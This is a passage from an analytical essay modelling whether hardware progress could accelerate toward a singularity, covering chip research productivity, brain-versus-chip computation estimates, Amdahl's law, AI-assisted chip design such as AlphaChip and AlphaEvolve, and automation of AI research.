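### Whether transistor density is the right output

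Engineers also work to make chips faster, cheaper and more energy-efficient. A transistor count does not measure those improvements, so it may understate what the researchers achieved. It can also overstate what buyers gained, because more transistors do not always mean more computation for the same money.

We can make a rough estimate for price-performance. Its growth rate, g, has not been constant, so the equation has to be applied at two dates:

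d = [a log(E₂/E₁) − log(g₂/g₁)] / log(V₂/V₁).

Growth in price-performance has been measured for two decades centered on 1980 and 2010. It was about 22% a year in the first, in Nordhaus's data, and 20% in the second, in Coyle and Hampton's data for central processors. Price-performance rose about 6 million-fold between 1980 and 2010. If research effort grew at its average rate, it rose 7.7-fold, so d is 0.13 when a is 1. Using graphics processors for the second decade gives a d of 0.10.

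These estimates combine data from different kinds of machines, but they fall in the same range as those for chip density. Price-performance has also become harder to improve, though perhaps somewhat more slowly than chip density has.

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* makes a more basic objection to the use of percentage growth. It questions why anyone should be surprised that doubling chip density takes more researchers now that chips are already 32 million times as dense as in the early 1970s. Doubling the density of a current chip adds far more transistors than doubling that of an early one. *Must-Read* also argues that being easy to write down does not make exponential growth the natural default model.

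Guzey and colleagues show that the measured change in research productivity depends heavily on whether an idea is assumed to add a fixed percentage of transistors or a fixed number. With a fixed percentage, productivity fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. With a fixed number, it rose about 64,000-fold, because chips gained about 1.2 million times as many transistors a year in 2014 as in 1971.

Bloom and colleagues acknowledge there is no natural unit for ideas. They say the question in their title might more accurately be whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. That is the relevant question here because the doubling time measures percentage growth. The critics agree that, for this question, it makes no difference how many transistors an idea adds. Their objection is a good reason not to conclude that chip engineers are running out of ideas, but it does not affect the estimate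 of d.

### Moore's Law as a target

The doubling time may also affect research effort, the reverse of what we have assumed so far, because chip companies knew about Moore's Law and planned around it. Bloom and colleagues mention that people often regard doubling transistor density as a goal for research programmes. If companies settle on a two-year schedule and then spend whatever it takes to meet it, the schedule determines the effort.

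The same equation describes this case. With the growth rate fixed at 35% and a = 1, we can solve for effort:

E = 0.35V^d / c.

If rising density causes the growth in effort, each doubling of density makes companies increase their effort by 14%. The numbers are the same as in the earlier calculation, so the overall trends cannot show which causes the other.

The two accounts differ on what would happen if companies had more money. If effort sets the pace, a large increase in research spending would shorten the doubling time, at least for a while. If companies are following a schedule, they might use the money to make the next generation more reliable or to start work on the one after it, and still release their chips on time.

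A schedule cannot be the whole explanation, because setting a target does not make it achievable. For example, clock speeds stalled despite the industry's roadmap. A target can keep progress from running ahead of schedule and can lead companies to spend more when they fall behind, but they still need enough researchers, equipment and good ideas to meet it.

Companies may also have spent more than the schedule required. Bloom and colleagues suggest that firms throughout the economy may have moved towards "defensive" research, meant to protect their market position. If chip companies did so, some of the 18-fold rise contributed nothing to density, and d is smaller than 0.19.

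They attribute the rise in semiconductor research to demand. Computer chips are useful in so many industries that it remained worthwhile to pay for improvements even as they became more expensive. Better computers could therefore also affect the pace of research by attracting more buyers, whose money pays for more researchers. Computing power would then influence the growth rate even if computers did none of the research. Growth would stay exponential as long as research budgets rose just fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty of making improvements.

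Short-term changes could help distinguish these explanations. If effort sets the pace, the doubling time should respond to booms and slumps in research spending. We calculate from the equation that half the effect of a single increase in effort would remain after about ten years. If companies follow a schedule, the doubling time should stay steady while spending rises and falls with the difficulty of each generation. Testing this would require growth rates measured separately for each period, but Bloom and colleagues assumed a constant 35%.

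## Whether biological computation belongs in the count

Research effort is measured in people and money, while hardware performance is measured in operations per second. A model that combines the contributions of people and machines needs one unit for both. One option is to include biological computation, which is the information processing of human brains expressed in computer operations per second. Including it changes the forecast a great deal, because on most estimates brains still do far more processing than all the world's AI chips.

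### Total brainpower and total computer power

In the 1998 debate with Finney and others, Hanson objected to Vinge's view of the singularity, arguing that progress had not followed the speed of the brains or computers behind it. Finney doubted that Vinge had such a simple relationship in mind. He expected a threshold below which primitive simulation tools make no real difference. He suggested comparing total brainpower with total computer power, and said computers would dominate the combined total within a few decades. If computers had problem-solving methods as good as people's, he thought it plausible that problem-solving ability would grow by a similar factor as their power reached thousands, then millions, then billions of times humanity's.

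Finney's comparison is a better answer to Hanson's objections than the replies Finney gave. Total brainpower is the number of brains times the power of each, so it rose with population even though the speed of each brain stayed constant. Computers in 1998 still added very little to that total. Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, rated a personal computer of 1997 at a little over 100 million instructions per second and a human brain at about 10^14. By our calculation, a billion such computers, more than the world then had, would have amounted to about a six-millionth of the brainpower of six billion people. Closing that gap would take 22 or 23 doublings, or 34 to 45 years at 18 months to two years per doubling, so Finney's "few decades" was reasonable.

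Hanson replied that even if total computer power was what mattered, and it kept growing at present rates once it dominated the economy, the result would be a doubling every two years at most. He wasn't sure this was fast enough for Vinge's scenario. But he assumed that computers would keep improving at the same rate when they did most of the research, an assumption Moravec dropped five months later.

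### Moravec's combined model

In his 1999 note, Moravec called it most realistic to assume that people keep working at a steady pace while growing computer power gradually overtakes them:

V = exp(W)

dW/dt = 1 + V.

The 1 is humanity's contribution, so V is the computers' contribution relative to humanity's. To solve the equations, divide by 1 + exp(W) and then multiply the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(−W):

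exp(−W) dW / (exp(−W) + 1) = dt.

Integrating gives −log(exp(−W) + 1) = t, if we again set the clock so that the constant is zero. Rearranging gives

V = 1/(exp(−t) − 1),

which becomes infinite at t = 0. Long before that date, V is close to exp(t), the result for people alone. Just before it, V is close to −1/t, the result for computers alone.

The time left is ln(1 + 1/V) in Moravec's units of time. If people alone would double computing power every two years, one unit is 2/ln 2, or about 2.9 years, so the time left is 2 log₂(1 + 1/V) years. The table gives our calculations.

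| Computers' contribution relative to humanity's | Years to the singularity | Next doubling takes |
|---|---|---|
| One millionth | 39.9 | 2 years less 91 seconds |
| One thousandth | 19.9 | 2 years less a day |
| One hundredth | 13.3 | 2 years less ten days |
| One tenth | 6.9 | 21 months |
| Equal | 2.0 | 10 months |
| Ten times | 0.3 | 7 weeks |

With a starting value of one millionth, the growth rate rises by only a tenth in the first 33 of the 40 years, and nearly all the acceleration comes in the last seven. After 33 years, computing power is 10% higher than people alone would have made it.

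The computers' share of the research, V/(1 + V), equals exp(t). It doubles every two years, the old human pace, until it reaches 100% at the singularity. A share of 1% is therefore less than seven doublings from the singularity, although its effect on the growth rate is still too small to measure.

In the performance record, the exponent b measures how strongly the growth rate responds to computing power. We derive from Moravec's combined model that b at any moment equals the computers' share of the research. If nothing else had changed, the long-run estimates of 0.02 to 0.04 for b would mean that computers did 2% to 4% of the research.

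Moravec also solved the combined model for his weaker assumption about knowledge, V = W². With dW/dt = 1 + V as before, the solution is

W = tan(t) and V = tan²(t).

If W starts at 0, the singularity comes at t = π/2, and people and computers contribute equally at t = π/4. The growth rate of V is now 2(W + 1/W), which falls until W reaches 1 and then rises. The doubling time therefore lengthens until computers do half the research, then shrinks.

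Rising difficulty has a similar effect. Suppose it divides the growth rate by V^d, as in the equation for chip research, while the human contribution stays constant. By our calculation, the doubling time then lengthens until the computers' share of the research reaches d, or 19% if d is 0.19. The slowdown in central processors since 2005 is therefore compatible with computers contributing substantially to the research.

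### How much computing brains and machines do

Moravec's equations don't depend on brains performing operations. The human contribution is 1, whatever it consists of. Operations matter only when we try to estimate V by comparing the world's computers with its brains.

Kurzweil estimated that one brain performs 10^16 calculations per second. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, he multiplied this by a population rounded up to ten billion to get 10^26 for humanity. Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts for *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, and reached a much less definite answer.

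The most common method is to count the brief electrical pulses that nerve cells send one another across connections called synapses. Multiplying the number of synapses by the pulses each carries per second, and by the calculations needed to imitate one pulse, gives the total calculations per second. The physicist Max Tegmark, for example, assumed 10^11 cells with 10^4 connections each and one pulse per second, which gives 10^15. Kurzweil also gave a higher figure, 10^19, for a simulation that captures the finer behaviour of each cell. He assumed only 10^3 connections per cell, but a hundred pulses per second and a thousand calculations per pulse.

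Moravec scaled up from the human retina, a part of the brain whose function engineers could already imitate. He compared its motion and edge detectors with computer vision programs and estimated that it does the work of 10^9 instructions per second. He took the brain to be 100,000 times larger, which gives 10^14 instructions per second. A third method divides the brain's power, about 20 watts, by the minimum energy that physics requires for an irreversible operation. Sandberg used it to calculate a ceiling of roughly 2 × 10^22 operations per second.

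Carlsmith found it plausible that 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain. He thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, given the right software, and put the chance that a computer needs more than 10^21 FLOP/s at under 10%.

For machines, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts each AI chip into an equivalent number of Nvidia H100s by comparing their peak rates of 8-bit operations. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 of these a second. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) implies that manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 12 million H100s by the middle of 2025. According to Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, the total grew 2.6-fold in a year. A Russian news report, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), says that year ran from the second quarter of 2025 to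 the second quarter of 2026. By our calculation, the total was therefore equivalent to about 31 million H100s by mid-2026, or 6 × 10^22 operations per second. This leaves out personal computers, phones and ordinary servers, and some of the newest AI chips had not yet been installed.

The table compares this total with the brains of 8.2 billion people. The calculations are ours, and for the last column we again assume that people alone would double computing power every two years.

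| Operations per second per brain | Whose figure | Brains matched by installed AI chips | AI chips relative to humanity | Years to the singularity in the combined model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | Carlsmith, low end | 6 billion | 0.73 | 2.5 |
| 10^14 | Moravec | 600 million | 1/14 | 8 |
| 10^15 | Carlsmith, probably enough | 60 million | 1/140 | 14 |
| 10^16 | Kurzweil | 6 million | 1/1,400 | 21 |
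| 10^17 | Carlsmith, high end | 600,000 | 1/14,000 | 27 |
| 10^19 | Kurzweil, detailed simulation | 6,000 | 1/1.4 million | 41 |
| 10^21 | Carlsmith, under 10% chance of needing more | 60 | 1/140 million | 54 |

Each factor of ten in the brain estimate moves the predicted date of the singularity by up to 6.6 years. Carlsmith's plausible range alone therefore produces a spread of about 25 years, from 2.5 to 27.

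These dates also leave out the growth in spending on computers. Epoch AI estimates that the largest cloud companies' capital spending has grown by about 70% a year, while chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year. If the installed total kept growing 2.6-fold a year, it would pass Kurzweil's figure for the brains of everyone now alive in less than eight years. That growth rate is unlikely to last, since spending on AI chips and data centres is already approaching a trillion dollars a year.

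### Arguments for leaving brains out

Kurzweil's equations have no human term, and he doesn't explain why. Moravec compared the humans-only, computers-only and combined models but preferred the combined one. The arguments in this section for excluding biological computation are therefore our own, although some of the facts behind them come from others.

Hardly any of the world's brain activity goes into chip research. Most people do other work, and even an engineer's brain spends much of its capacity on vision, movement and balance. A raw count of brains therefore gives implausible results. The United Nations' projection of 10.3 billion people in the mid-2080s implies that the population will grow by about 35 million a year on average. At 10^16 operations per brain, each year's growth adds almost six times as much computation as all the AI chips in the world, but it seems very unlikely to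 add six times as much to the design of computers.

How much computation a brain counts for also depends on the task. In *Power and Presence*, Moravec put a person's ability to do general-purpose calculation at less than one instruction per second. At that rate, all of humanity simulating a circuit step by step by hand would be more than 200,000 times slower than a single H100. But for inventing a new kind of transistor, a brain may be equivalent to 10^16 operations per second or more.

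Moravec's example of chess is an intermediate case. Machines reached world-champion strength when their specialised processing power was about a thirtieth of his estimate for a brain. He found it plausible that Garry Kasparov, though hardly anyone else, could apply his brainpower to chess at one-thirtieth efficiency. No one knows how efficiently a chip designer's brain designs chips.

Another argument is that owners can copy computing power, speed it up or switch it to a new task overnight, which nobody can do with a brain. In 2026, for example, Anthropic agreed to rent a whole data centre from its competitor xAI, with the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI. At 10^15 operations per second per brain, that single contract covered the processing power of 600,000 people, while training that many engineers would take decades.

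But societies also move people between tasks, though more slowly. Damien Sullivan, who took part in the debate with Finney and colleagues, described the market economy as an ocean of minds that forms large structures and dissolves them again, citing war production in the 1940s, the Moon landings and the companies of Silicon Valley. The number of researchers can also grow much faster than the population, as it did in the chip industry. The difficulty of copying brains justifies treating the human contribution as slow to change, but not setting it to zero.

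The conversion into operations is a more serious problem. Carlsmith compares it to asking how many bricks are equivalent to a steel bridge. One can estimate how many bricks would be enough to build a bridge that does the same job, but the steel bridge contains no bricks, and a brick bridge might need fewer than the estimate. Likewise, he estimates how much computing would be enough to match a brain's performance, given the right software and sufficient memory. Neuroscientists have had a wiring map of the 302 nerve cells of the roundworm *C. elegans* since 1986, but when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations.

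Even between two computers, the conversion depends on the task. Li measured the capacity of AI chips to run agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps. This capacity grew 4.6-fold in the same year that peak 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold, because memory and the connections between chips also affect it. Operations are therefore an unreliable measure for comparing Nvidia chips with each other, and a much worse one for comparing a chip with a brain.

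The last argument against counting biological computation is that it makes the model hard to test. At Kurzweil's figure, all the AI chips in the world add less than a tenth of one percent to humanity's total. A model with such a large and nearly constant human term predicts no visible acceleration, so a steady doubling time can't count against it. The computers-only model makes a much sharper prediction, which the record has refuted. That sharpness makes it more useful for testing how strongly computers affect research, but it doesn't make the model true, and the effect of computers may be hard to detect simply because it is small.

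### Arguments for keeping people in

People made all the progress that led to the first computers. In Kurzweil's equations, knowledge doesn't grow when computing power is zero, and computing power depends on knowledge, so computing power that starts at zero stays at zero forever. His solution avoids this by starting from an amount of knowledge, W₀, that the equations don't explain.

Moravec's computers-only model implies a past that is just as implausible, even though computing power, V, is never exactly zero in it. The doubling time is inversely proportional to V, so if it is two years now, it was two million years when computers were a millionth as powerful. Yet price-performance improved by far more than a millionfold in the six decades after the Second World War.

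The unit in Nordhaus's long record is a person with pencil and paper. If that person counts as computing power at the start of the series, the model already includes biological computation, and dropping it later is odd. One could argue that V was never zero because pencils and adding machines are also computing equipment, but this leaves out the person doing the calculation.

Leaving people out also makes the predicted time to the singularity far too short. Suppose that computers contribute a hundredth as much as people and that the doubling time is close to two years. The combined model then puts the singularity 13.3 years away. Attributing all the present growth to computers gives dV/dt = kV² and a singularity in 2.9 years. If computers contribute only a millionth as much as people, the computers-only model still gives 2.9 years, but the combined model gives 40 years.

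The human contribution therefore belongs in any model of hardware progress. The arguments for excluding it are good reasons not to measure it by counting all the world's brains and converting them into operations. Research effort is a better measure, because it excludes most of the irrelevant brain activity and doesn't require any assumption about synapses. Measured this way, the human contribution hasn't been constant.

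### Counting only the brains of chip researchers

A possible compromise is to keep the conversion into operations but apply it only to chip researchers. We assume there are a million of them, which is probably too many. Even at $100,000 each, their pay alone would be $100 billion a year.

On most estimates of the brain's computing power, the world's AI chips already perform more computation than the brains of a million researchers. The 6 × 10^22 operations per second installed by mid-2026 match six million brains at Kurzweil's figure of 10^16 per brain, and 60 million at 10^15. The researchers would still exceed the chips only if each brain performed more than 6 × 10^16 operations per second. According to Epoch AI, the largest single site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the equivalent of 1.475 million H100s, which would match about three million researchers at 10^15 operations per second per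 brain.

If biological and computer operations added up one for one, the combined model would now give a very short doubling time. Because of the delay between design and sale, a fairer test uses the computers that existed when designers were working on the chips sold up to 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, to about 20 million H100s. If it also tripled in each of the two previous years, it was about 0.7 million at the end of 2022, or 1.5 × 10^21 operations per second. The table applies the combined model to both dates, assuming a doubling time of two years for people alone.

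| Operations per second per brain | AI chips relative to a million researchers, end of 2022 | Implied doubling time | AI chips relative to a million researchers, mid-2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 150 | 5 days | 6,000 | 3 hours |
| 10^15 | 1.5 | 10 months | 60 | 12 days |
| 10^16 | 0.15 | 21 months | 6 | 3 months |
| 10^17 | 0.015 | 2 years | 0.6 | 15 months |

The measured doubling time for AI chips from 2023 to 2025 was 1.7 years, with a range of 1.4 to 2.3. This rules out adding brain and chip operations one for one at 10^13 operations per brain. The result doesn't depend on our guess about the stock of chips in 2022. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's sales of one chip, the A100, were equivalent to about 47,000 H100s in the first quarter of that year. At 10^13, the chips sold in that quarter alone provide nine times as much computation as a million researchers.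 Rising difficulty could have hidden some acceleration, but it could hardly have hidden a tenfold increase.

One-for-one addition also fails at 10^15, though less badly. At Kurzweil's 10^16, the predicted 21 months fits the measurement, so the record up to 2025 can't be used to test one-for-one addition.

Even where it fails, the test is biased, because it counts only the people who work on chips but counts all AI chips, most of which are used for other purposes. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI split its computing in 2025 roughly evenly between serving customers and its own research and development, which is mainly research on AI models. Other companies use AI chips to choose which posts and advertisements people see.

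If a fraction f of installed computing is used for hardware research, and each of its operations is worth e times as much as one in a researcher's brain, the computers' contribution is the ratio in the table multiplied by f and e. The shortest doubling time in the measured range, 1.4 years, corresponds to growth 43% faster than people alone would achieve. If nothing else affected the growth rate, fe is at most about 0.3 (0.43/1.5) at 10^15 operations per brain, and about 0.003 at 10^13.

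A limit of 0.3 is very weak. Less than 30% of AI chips were almost certainly used for hardware research in 2022, so each operation spent on that research could have been worth as much as one in a researcher's brain. The missing acceleration therefore shows that most installed computing contributes little to chip research, but it doesn't show how much a chip designer gains from a computer used for that research.

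The chips that engineers are designing now will provide a stricter test when they reach the market. If Kurzweil's figure is right and the count includes every installed operation, their price-performance should double about every three months.

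## How far computers do the work of chip research

To learn how much chip designers gain from the computers they use, we need to look at which parts of their work computers already do and whether the remaining parts limit the pace. We can't tell this from the performance record.

### Assisting researchers and replacing them

Suppose that doubling computing power takes 12 months of work by computers and 12 months of work by people, one after the other. Each doubling makes the computers twice as fast but doesn't speed up the people. Successive doublings then take 24, 18, 15 and 13.5 months, and none can take less than 12, because the people's work still takes that long.

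Now suppose that computers do all of the work. The pace of research then depends only on their speed, so successive doublings take 24, 12, 6 and 3 months, as in Yudkowsky's 1996 argument.

Most real cases lie between the two. If computers do a share s of the work and become m times as fast, the pace rises by a factor of

1 / (1 − s + s/m).

Computer engineers know this formula as Amdahl's law. The table gives our calculations.

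| Share of the work computers do | Pace if they become 10 times as fast | Pace if they become 1,000 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 times | 1.1 times |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 9.9 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 91 times |
| 100% | 10 times | 1,000 times |

When computers do 90% of the work and are already ten times as fast, raising their share to 99% helps almost as much as making them another hundred times faster. The humanity model fits the top of the table well, while the computer-aided model holds only at or near the bottom row.

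### What design software does

Electronic design automation software lays out, simulates and checks chip designs. Engineers describe a circuit's function in a language such as Verilog, and a synthesis program translates the description into logic gates. Other programs handle the later stages, but each stage also depends on something that software can't supply.

| Step | What the software does | What still has to wait |
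|---|---|---|
| Layout | Places the components and routes the wires between them | Engineers set the constraints and rework circuits that are too slow |
| Simulation | Calculates how a circuit will behave before anyone makes it | The calculation needs measurements of real transistors |
| Verification | Looks for cases in which the design gives a wrong result | Engineers decide what counts as correct and trace the causes of errors |
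| Mask correction | Alters the printing pattern to compensate for blurring | The factory prints test wafers and measures them |

A mask is the stencil through which light prints one layer of a chip. The smallest features are smaller than the wavelength of light that most chip-printing machines use, so a plain stencil would print blurred shapes. Mask correction software calculates a distorted pattern that prints the intended shapes on the silicon.

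After a chip's design is finished, a factory needs months to turn blank wafers into working chips. A new manufacturing process takes years of experiments and may need a new factory. *GATE* puts the time from the start of a factory's construction to production at 1.6 to 2.2 years.

Computers therefore already do nearly all of the design work if we count operations. No team could route the wires of a chip with 80 billion transistors by hand. But Amdahl's law uses each task's share of the total time, and tasks that software does quickly take up very little of it. The rest goes to the slower work done by people, experiments and factories.

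### Yudkowsky's question about Intel's computers

Yudkowsky's 2008 thought experiment in *Sustained Strong Recursion* is one way to gauge how large that share is. If computing power normally doubled every 18 months, he expected Intel's engineers to take something like 19 months to double it with computers from 1998, and 17 months with sealed computers from 2018. Sealing the computers lets the engineers use their speed without learning how they were designed or made.

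Ten years of doubling every 18 months is 6.7 doublings, or a factor of about 100. If progress were proportional to computing power, the computers from 2018 would have cut the doubling time from 18 months to five days. Yudkowsky thought even a tenfold speed-up was far too much to expect. By our calculation, his figure of 17 months implies that each doubling of the engineers' computing power speeds up their work by 0.9%.

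He didn't work at Intel, and these were guesses. He reasoned that Intel probably spent little on computing compared with salaries and factories. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use a more exact version of this argument for AI companies. If a company divides its budget to get the most research for its money, 1% more of any input raises research effort by 1% multiplied by that input's share of the budget. A chip company that spent 5% of its research budget on computing would get 0.05% more research effort from 1% more computing power. If the same relation held for large changes, computers 100 times as powerful would raise its effort by about 26%. Yudkowsky's 17 months correspond to a budget share of 1.2%.

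A company's accounts could therefore be a better test of his guess than a thought experiment. But the relation is exact only for small changes. A company might spend very little on simulation because it is cheap, and still be unable to work without it.

Readers of the post disagreed about how much chip progress depended on faster computers. One argued that nobody could simulate the latest research chips on hardware from 1998, and that each new generation of manufacturing had depended on better simulations, but gave no sources. Another thought the hard part was getting smaller circuits to work reliably, after which a company could reuse its old design and still gain speed. If the second reader was right, manufacturing was the main limit.

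The people with direct experience support the first reader more than the second. Both the former Intel employee and Baumgartner at IBM described design work that used all the available computing power. For mask correction, some figures come from Nvidia, which sells the hardware. When it introduced its cuLitho software in 2023, Nvidia said that mask calculations were consuming tens of billions of processor hours a year and that a single mask could take two weeks. It said graphics processors could do the same job overnight.

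A two-week wait delays an engineer who needs the mask, but a new manufacturing process takes years, and much of the other work can continue while the calculation runs. These examples make it likely that Yudkowsky underestimated the harm from using ten-year-old computers. They are much weaker evidence against his 17-month figure, because they don't show that the engineers would have finished far sooner with better computers.

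### What AI has achieved in chip design

Conventional design software follows procedures that engineers wrote. Machine learning could change the comparison between all of humanity and computer-aided research as the driver of Moore's Law if it takes over work that still needs an engineer's judgement.

The best-known attempt is Google's. In a 2021 article in *Nature*, Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues described a program that learned by trial and error to place the large blocks of a chip. It finished a layout in under six hours, a job that took engineers months. The researchers judged its layouts at least as good as the engineers' in power consumption, speed and area.

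Other specialists disputed the result. A team at the University of California, San Diego, led by Andrew Kahng, reconstructed the method and reported in 2023 that commercial software and simulated annealing, a search method from the 1980s, generally did better. Google's researchers replied that the team had not trained the program on other chips first, had given it much less computing power and had stopped its training too early. Google has since named the program AlphaChip and reports using it in several generations of its AI chips. It says AlphaChip's layouts have wires roughly 3% to 6% shorter than those in its engineers' layouts.

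Much of this dispute is about what AlphaChip should be compared with. Months of manual work is a weak baseline if existing software can also do the job in hours. AlphaChip's use in real products is good evidence that its layouts work, but not that it beats the best alternative. The gain is also modest. Even on the generous assumption that 6% shorter wires make a chip 6% better overall, the gain would equal about two months of progress at a two-year doubling time.

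AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, uses language models to propose changes to computer code and keeps the ones that score well. It removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit intended for a future Google chip. The company reported in its paper that the usual synthesis software had independently found the same saving at a later stage, so AlphaEvolve's advantage was finding it earlier.

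AlphaEvolve also shows that a large improvement in one task can have a small effect overall. It made an important routine in the training of Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which reduced total training time by 1%. Chip design has even more steps that a faster routine wouldn't speed up, and hardware progress involves more than chip design.

AI companies reported much larger changes in 2026, but in software. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that AI completed 26% of the company's research and development with only high-level human supervision in August, up from 1% in March. Anthropic also reported that AI wrote more than 80% of the code the company approved in May, but this does not measure how much AI contributed to progress. OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails at some debugging tasks that experienced researchers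 can complete.

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), an analysis by the research organisation Forethought, gives several reasons to expect chip research to follow more slowly. Chip engineers often learn their specialised skills directly from one another, so there is less written material to train an AI on. Their tasks are more varied than those of AI researchers. Testing a new idea often takes a physical experiment, while a program can be tested by running it.

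### If machines supplied all the research effort

None of these results makes machines the chip researchers. We can use the equation for chip research to work out what would happen if they were. With E as research effort and V as computing power, it was

growth rate of V = cE^a / V^d.

When people do the research, E depends on how many of them companies hire. Suppose instead that machines do all of it, on a fixed budget. If V is price-performance, twice the computing power per dollar runs twice as many artificial researchers, or the same number at twice the speed. Then E = kV, where k is a constant, and

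growth rate of V = ck^a V^(a−d).

If a is greater than d, the growth rate rises with V, because each improvement adds more research effort than the rising difficulty takes away. If a equals d, the two cancel and the doubling time is fixed, as in the constant-design-time argument. If a is less than d, progress slows down even though machines do all the research. Solomonoff left out rising difficulty, in effect setting d to zero.

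The estimate of d from chip research was 0.19 with a = 1, which puts hardware well within the accelerating case. Each doubling would take 57% (2^−0.81) as long as the one before. If the first took two years, the next three would take about 14, 8 and 4.5 months, and the equation would reach infinity after 4.7 years.

People can set the pace today, and machines could still speed it up later. The same equation applies in both cases, with the same values of a and d. As long as people supply the research effort E, better chips don't add to it, and the doubling time depends on hiring. Once machines supply the effort, every better chip increases E. We can learn from the past how progress responded to effort, but almost nothing about when machines will be able to supply that effort themselves.

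We found that, with a constant human workforce, hardware progress starts to accelerate when computers do 19% of the research. If human effort instead kept growing at its past rate of 6.8% a year, it would offset the rising difficulty of the research by itself. Any contribution from machines that grew in proportion to V would then shorten the doubling time, although at first by too little to notice.

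We can also use the condition to judge how far away the feedback is. If d is 0.19, each doubling of computing power has to raise total research effort by more than 14% for progress to accelerate without more people. Yudkowsky's guess about Intel amounts to an increase of only 0.9%, and with help of that size, the number of people would limit progress indefinitely.

Cunningham and colleagues apply the same kind of test to AI software. They calculate that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests of AI models, raised research productivity by 15%. They estimate the actual gain at about 9% per point, based on Anthropic engineers' own estimate that AI made them four times as productive over a 16-point rise. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but expect the effect of each point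 to grow.

The 14% and 15% figures are close only by coincidence, because one is per doubling of computing power and the other is per point on an index. Their main calculation also holds the supply of computing fixed and leaves hardware research for future work. It suggests that feedback in AI software is much closer to its threshold than feedback in hardware would be under Yudkowsky's guess, though both figures are rough.

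In Yudkowsky's own example of full replacement, the engineers are programs running on Intel's latest chips. Chips from six doublings in the future would make them work 64 times as fast, and progress as seen from outside would speed up equally. By our calculation, an obstacle that took ten years of their time would delay the rest of the world by only eight weeks. But Yudkowsky also assumed equally fast robotic hands and sensors, and an economy running at the same speed, without which the engineers would have to wait for the factory.

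### Research that machines cannot do by thinking

The estimate of d comes from total research spending, which pays for laboratories, test wafers and equipment as well as engineers. Forethought puts the historical return at about five doublings of computing power per dollar for each doubling of all hardware research inputs, close to the 5.1 doublings of chip density found earlier. The return must be lower if only the intellectual work doubles. Forethought still expects it to be more than one, and estimates a 65% chance that automating the intellectual work of chip companies would by itself produce acceleration.

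Let s now be the share of research effort that is intellectual work. If everything else stays fixed, effort varies as the amount of that work to the power s. If machines supply the intellectual work in proportion to V, the growth rate varies as V^(as−d). With a = 1, progress accelerates only if s is more than 0.19. This agrees with Forethought's figure of five doublings, which puts the threshold at one fifth, since 5 × 1/5 = 1.

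Physical limits raise that threshold. Forethought estimates that chips could improve about 100-fold with the current kind of technology, and about a millionfold if they approached Landauer's limit, the minimum energy for an irreversible operation. *GATE* includes such limits by multiplying the growth rate of hardware efficiency by

(log H_max − log H) / (log H_max − log H_0),

where H is hardware efficiency, H_0 its starting value and H_max the ceiling. The factor starts at 1 and falls to 0 at the ceiling. With a millionfold ceiling, for example, it would be one half after a thousandfold improvement.

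The table combines this factor with our condition. We treat V and H as the same quantity and assume a doubling time of two years when machines take over.

| Intellectual work as a share of research effort | Length of each doubling relative to the last, without a ceiling | Shortest doubling time, 100-fold ceiling | Shortest doubling time, millionfold ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 57% | 6 months | 7 hours |
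| 50% | 81% | 1.9 years | 4 months |
| 30% | 93% | 2 years, at the start | 1.8 years |
| 19% | 100% | 2 years, at the start | 2 years, at the start |
| 10% | 106% | 2 years, at the start | 2 years, at the start |

Acceleration requires intellectual work to make up more than 26% of the effort with a millionfold ceiling, and more than 41% with a 100-fold ceiling. Under the 100-fold ceiling, even complete automation makes progress at most about four times as fast. Hardware progress can therefore accelerate dramatically only if intellectual work is a large share of the effort and chips move beyond present technology.

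The table assumes that s stays constant as thinking becomes cheap, which is doubtful. Cunningham and colleagues give a software example in which a program has two necessary parts and AI improves only one of them. As that part needs less computation, it makes up a smaller share of the program's total, so further improvements to it matter less and growth fades after an initial spurt. The equivalent in chip research would be millions of artificial engineers who have plenty of ideas but must wait a long time for test wafers.

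In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) find that such bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if machines take over the remaining tasks fast enough. That would keep s from falling. The outcome then depends on how fast machines take over these tasks, including physical experiments, and past chip research offers little evidence about this.

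### The time it takes to make better chips

The seven-hour doubling time in the table is impossible because nobody can make a chip that fast. Our equation leaves out the time spent in the factory.

The length of this delay depends partly on what counts as hardware progress. Forethought separates a chip-technology feedback loop, in which existing factories make better chips, from a chip-production loop, in which machines also build more factories. It expects the first to take months, because factories have to adopt the new technology and print a stock of chips, and the second to take years. Chan and colleagues write that hardware improvements typically depend on manufacturing and construction cycles that last years. They therefore leave hardware aside and focus on software, where a company can put a better AI system to work on research almost immediately.

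Better chips also have to replace old ones before they do much of the research. In *GATE*, hardware improvements benefit only new purchases, unlike software improvements, which benefit every computer already in use. The model's source for depreciation suggests that about 30% of computing hardware goes out of use each year, so replacing half of it takes about two years. Buyers could speed this up by spending more, but *GATE* assumes that the cost of expanding rises more than quadratically with the rate of expansion.

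Waste heat limits how much computing the Earth can support. The limit is 2 × 10^38 operations a year, assuming the best possible efficiency of current circuit technology and the use of 1% of the solar energy the Earth receives. By our calculation, this is about 100 million times what all the AI chips sold by mid-2026 could perform, so delays and the supply of factories would limit computing long before heat did.

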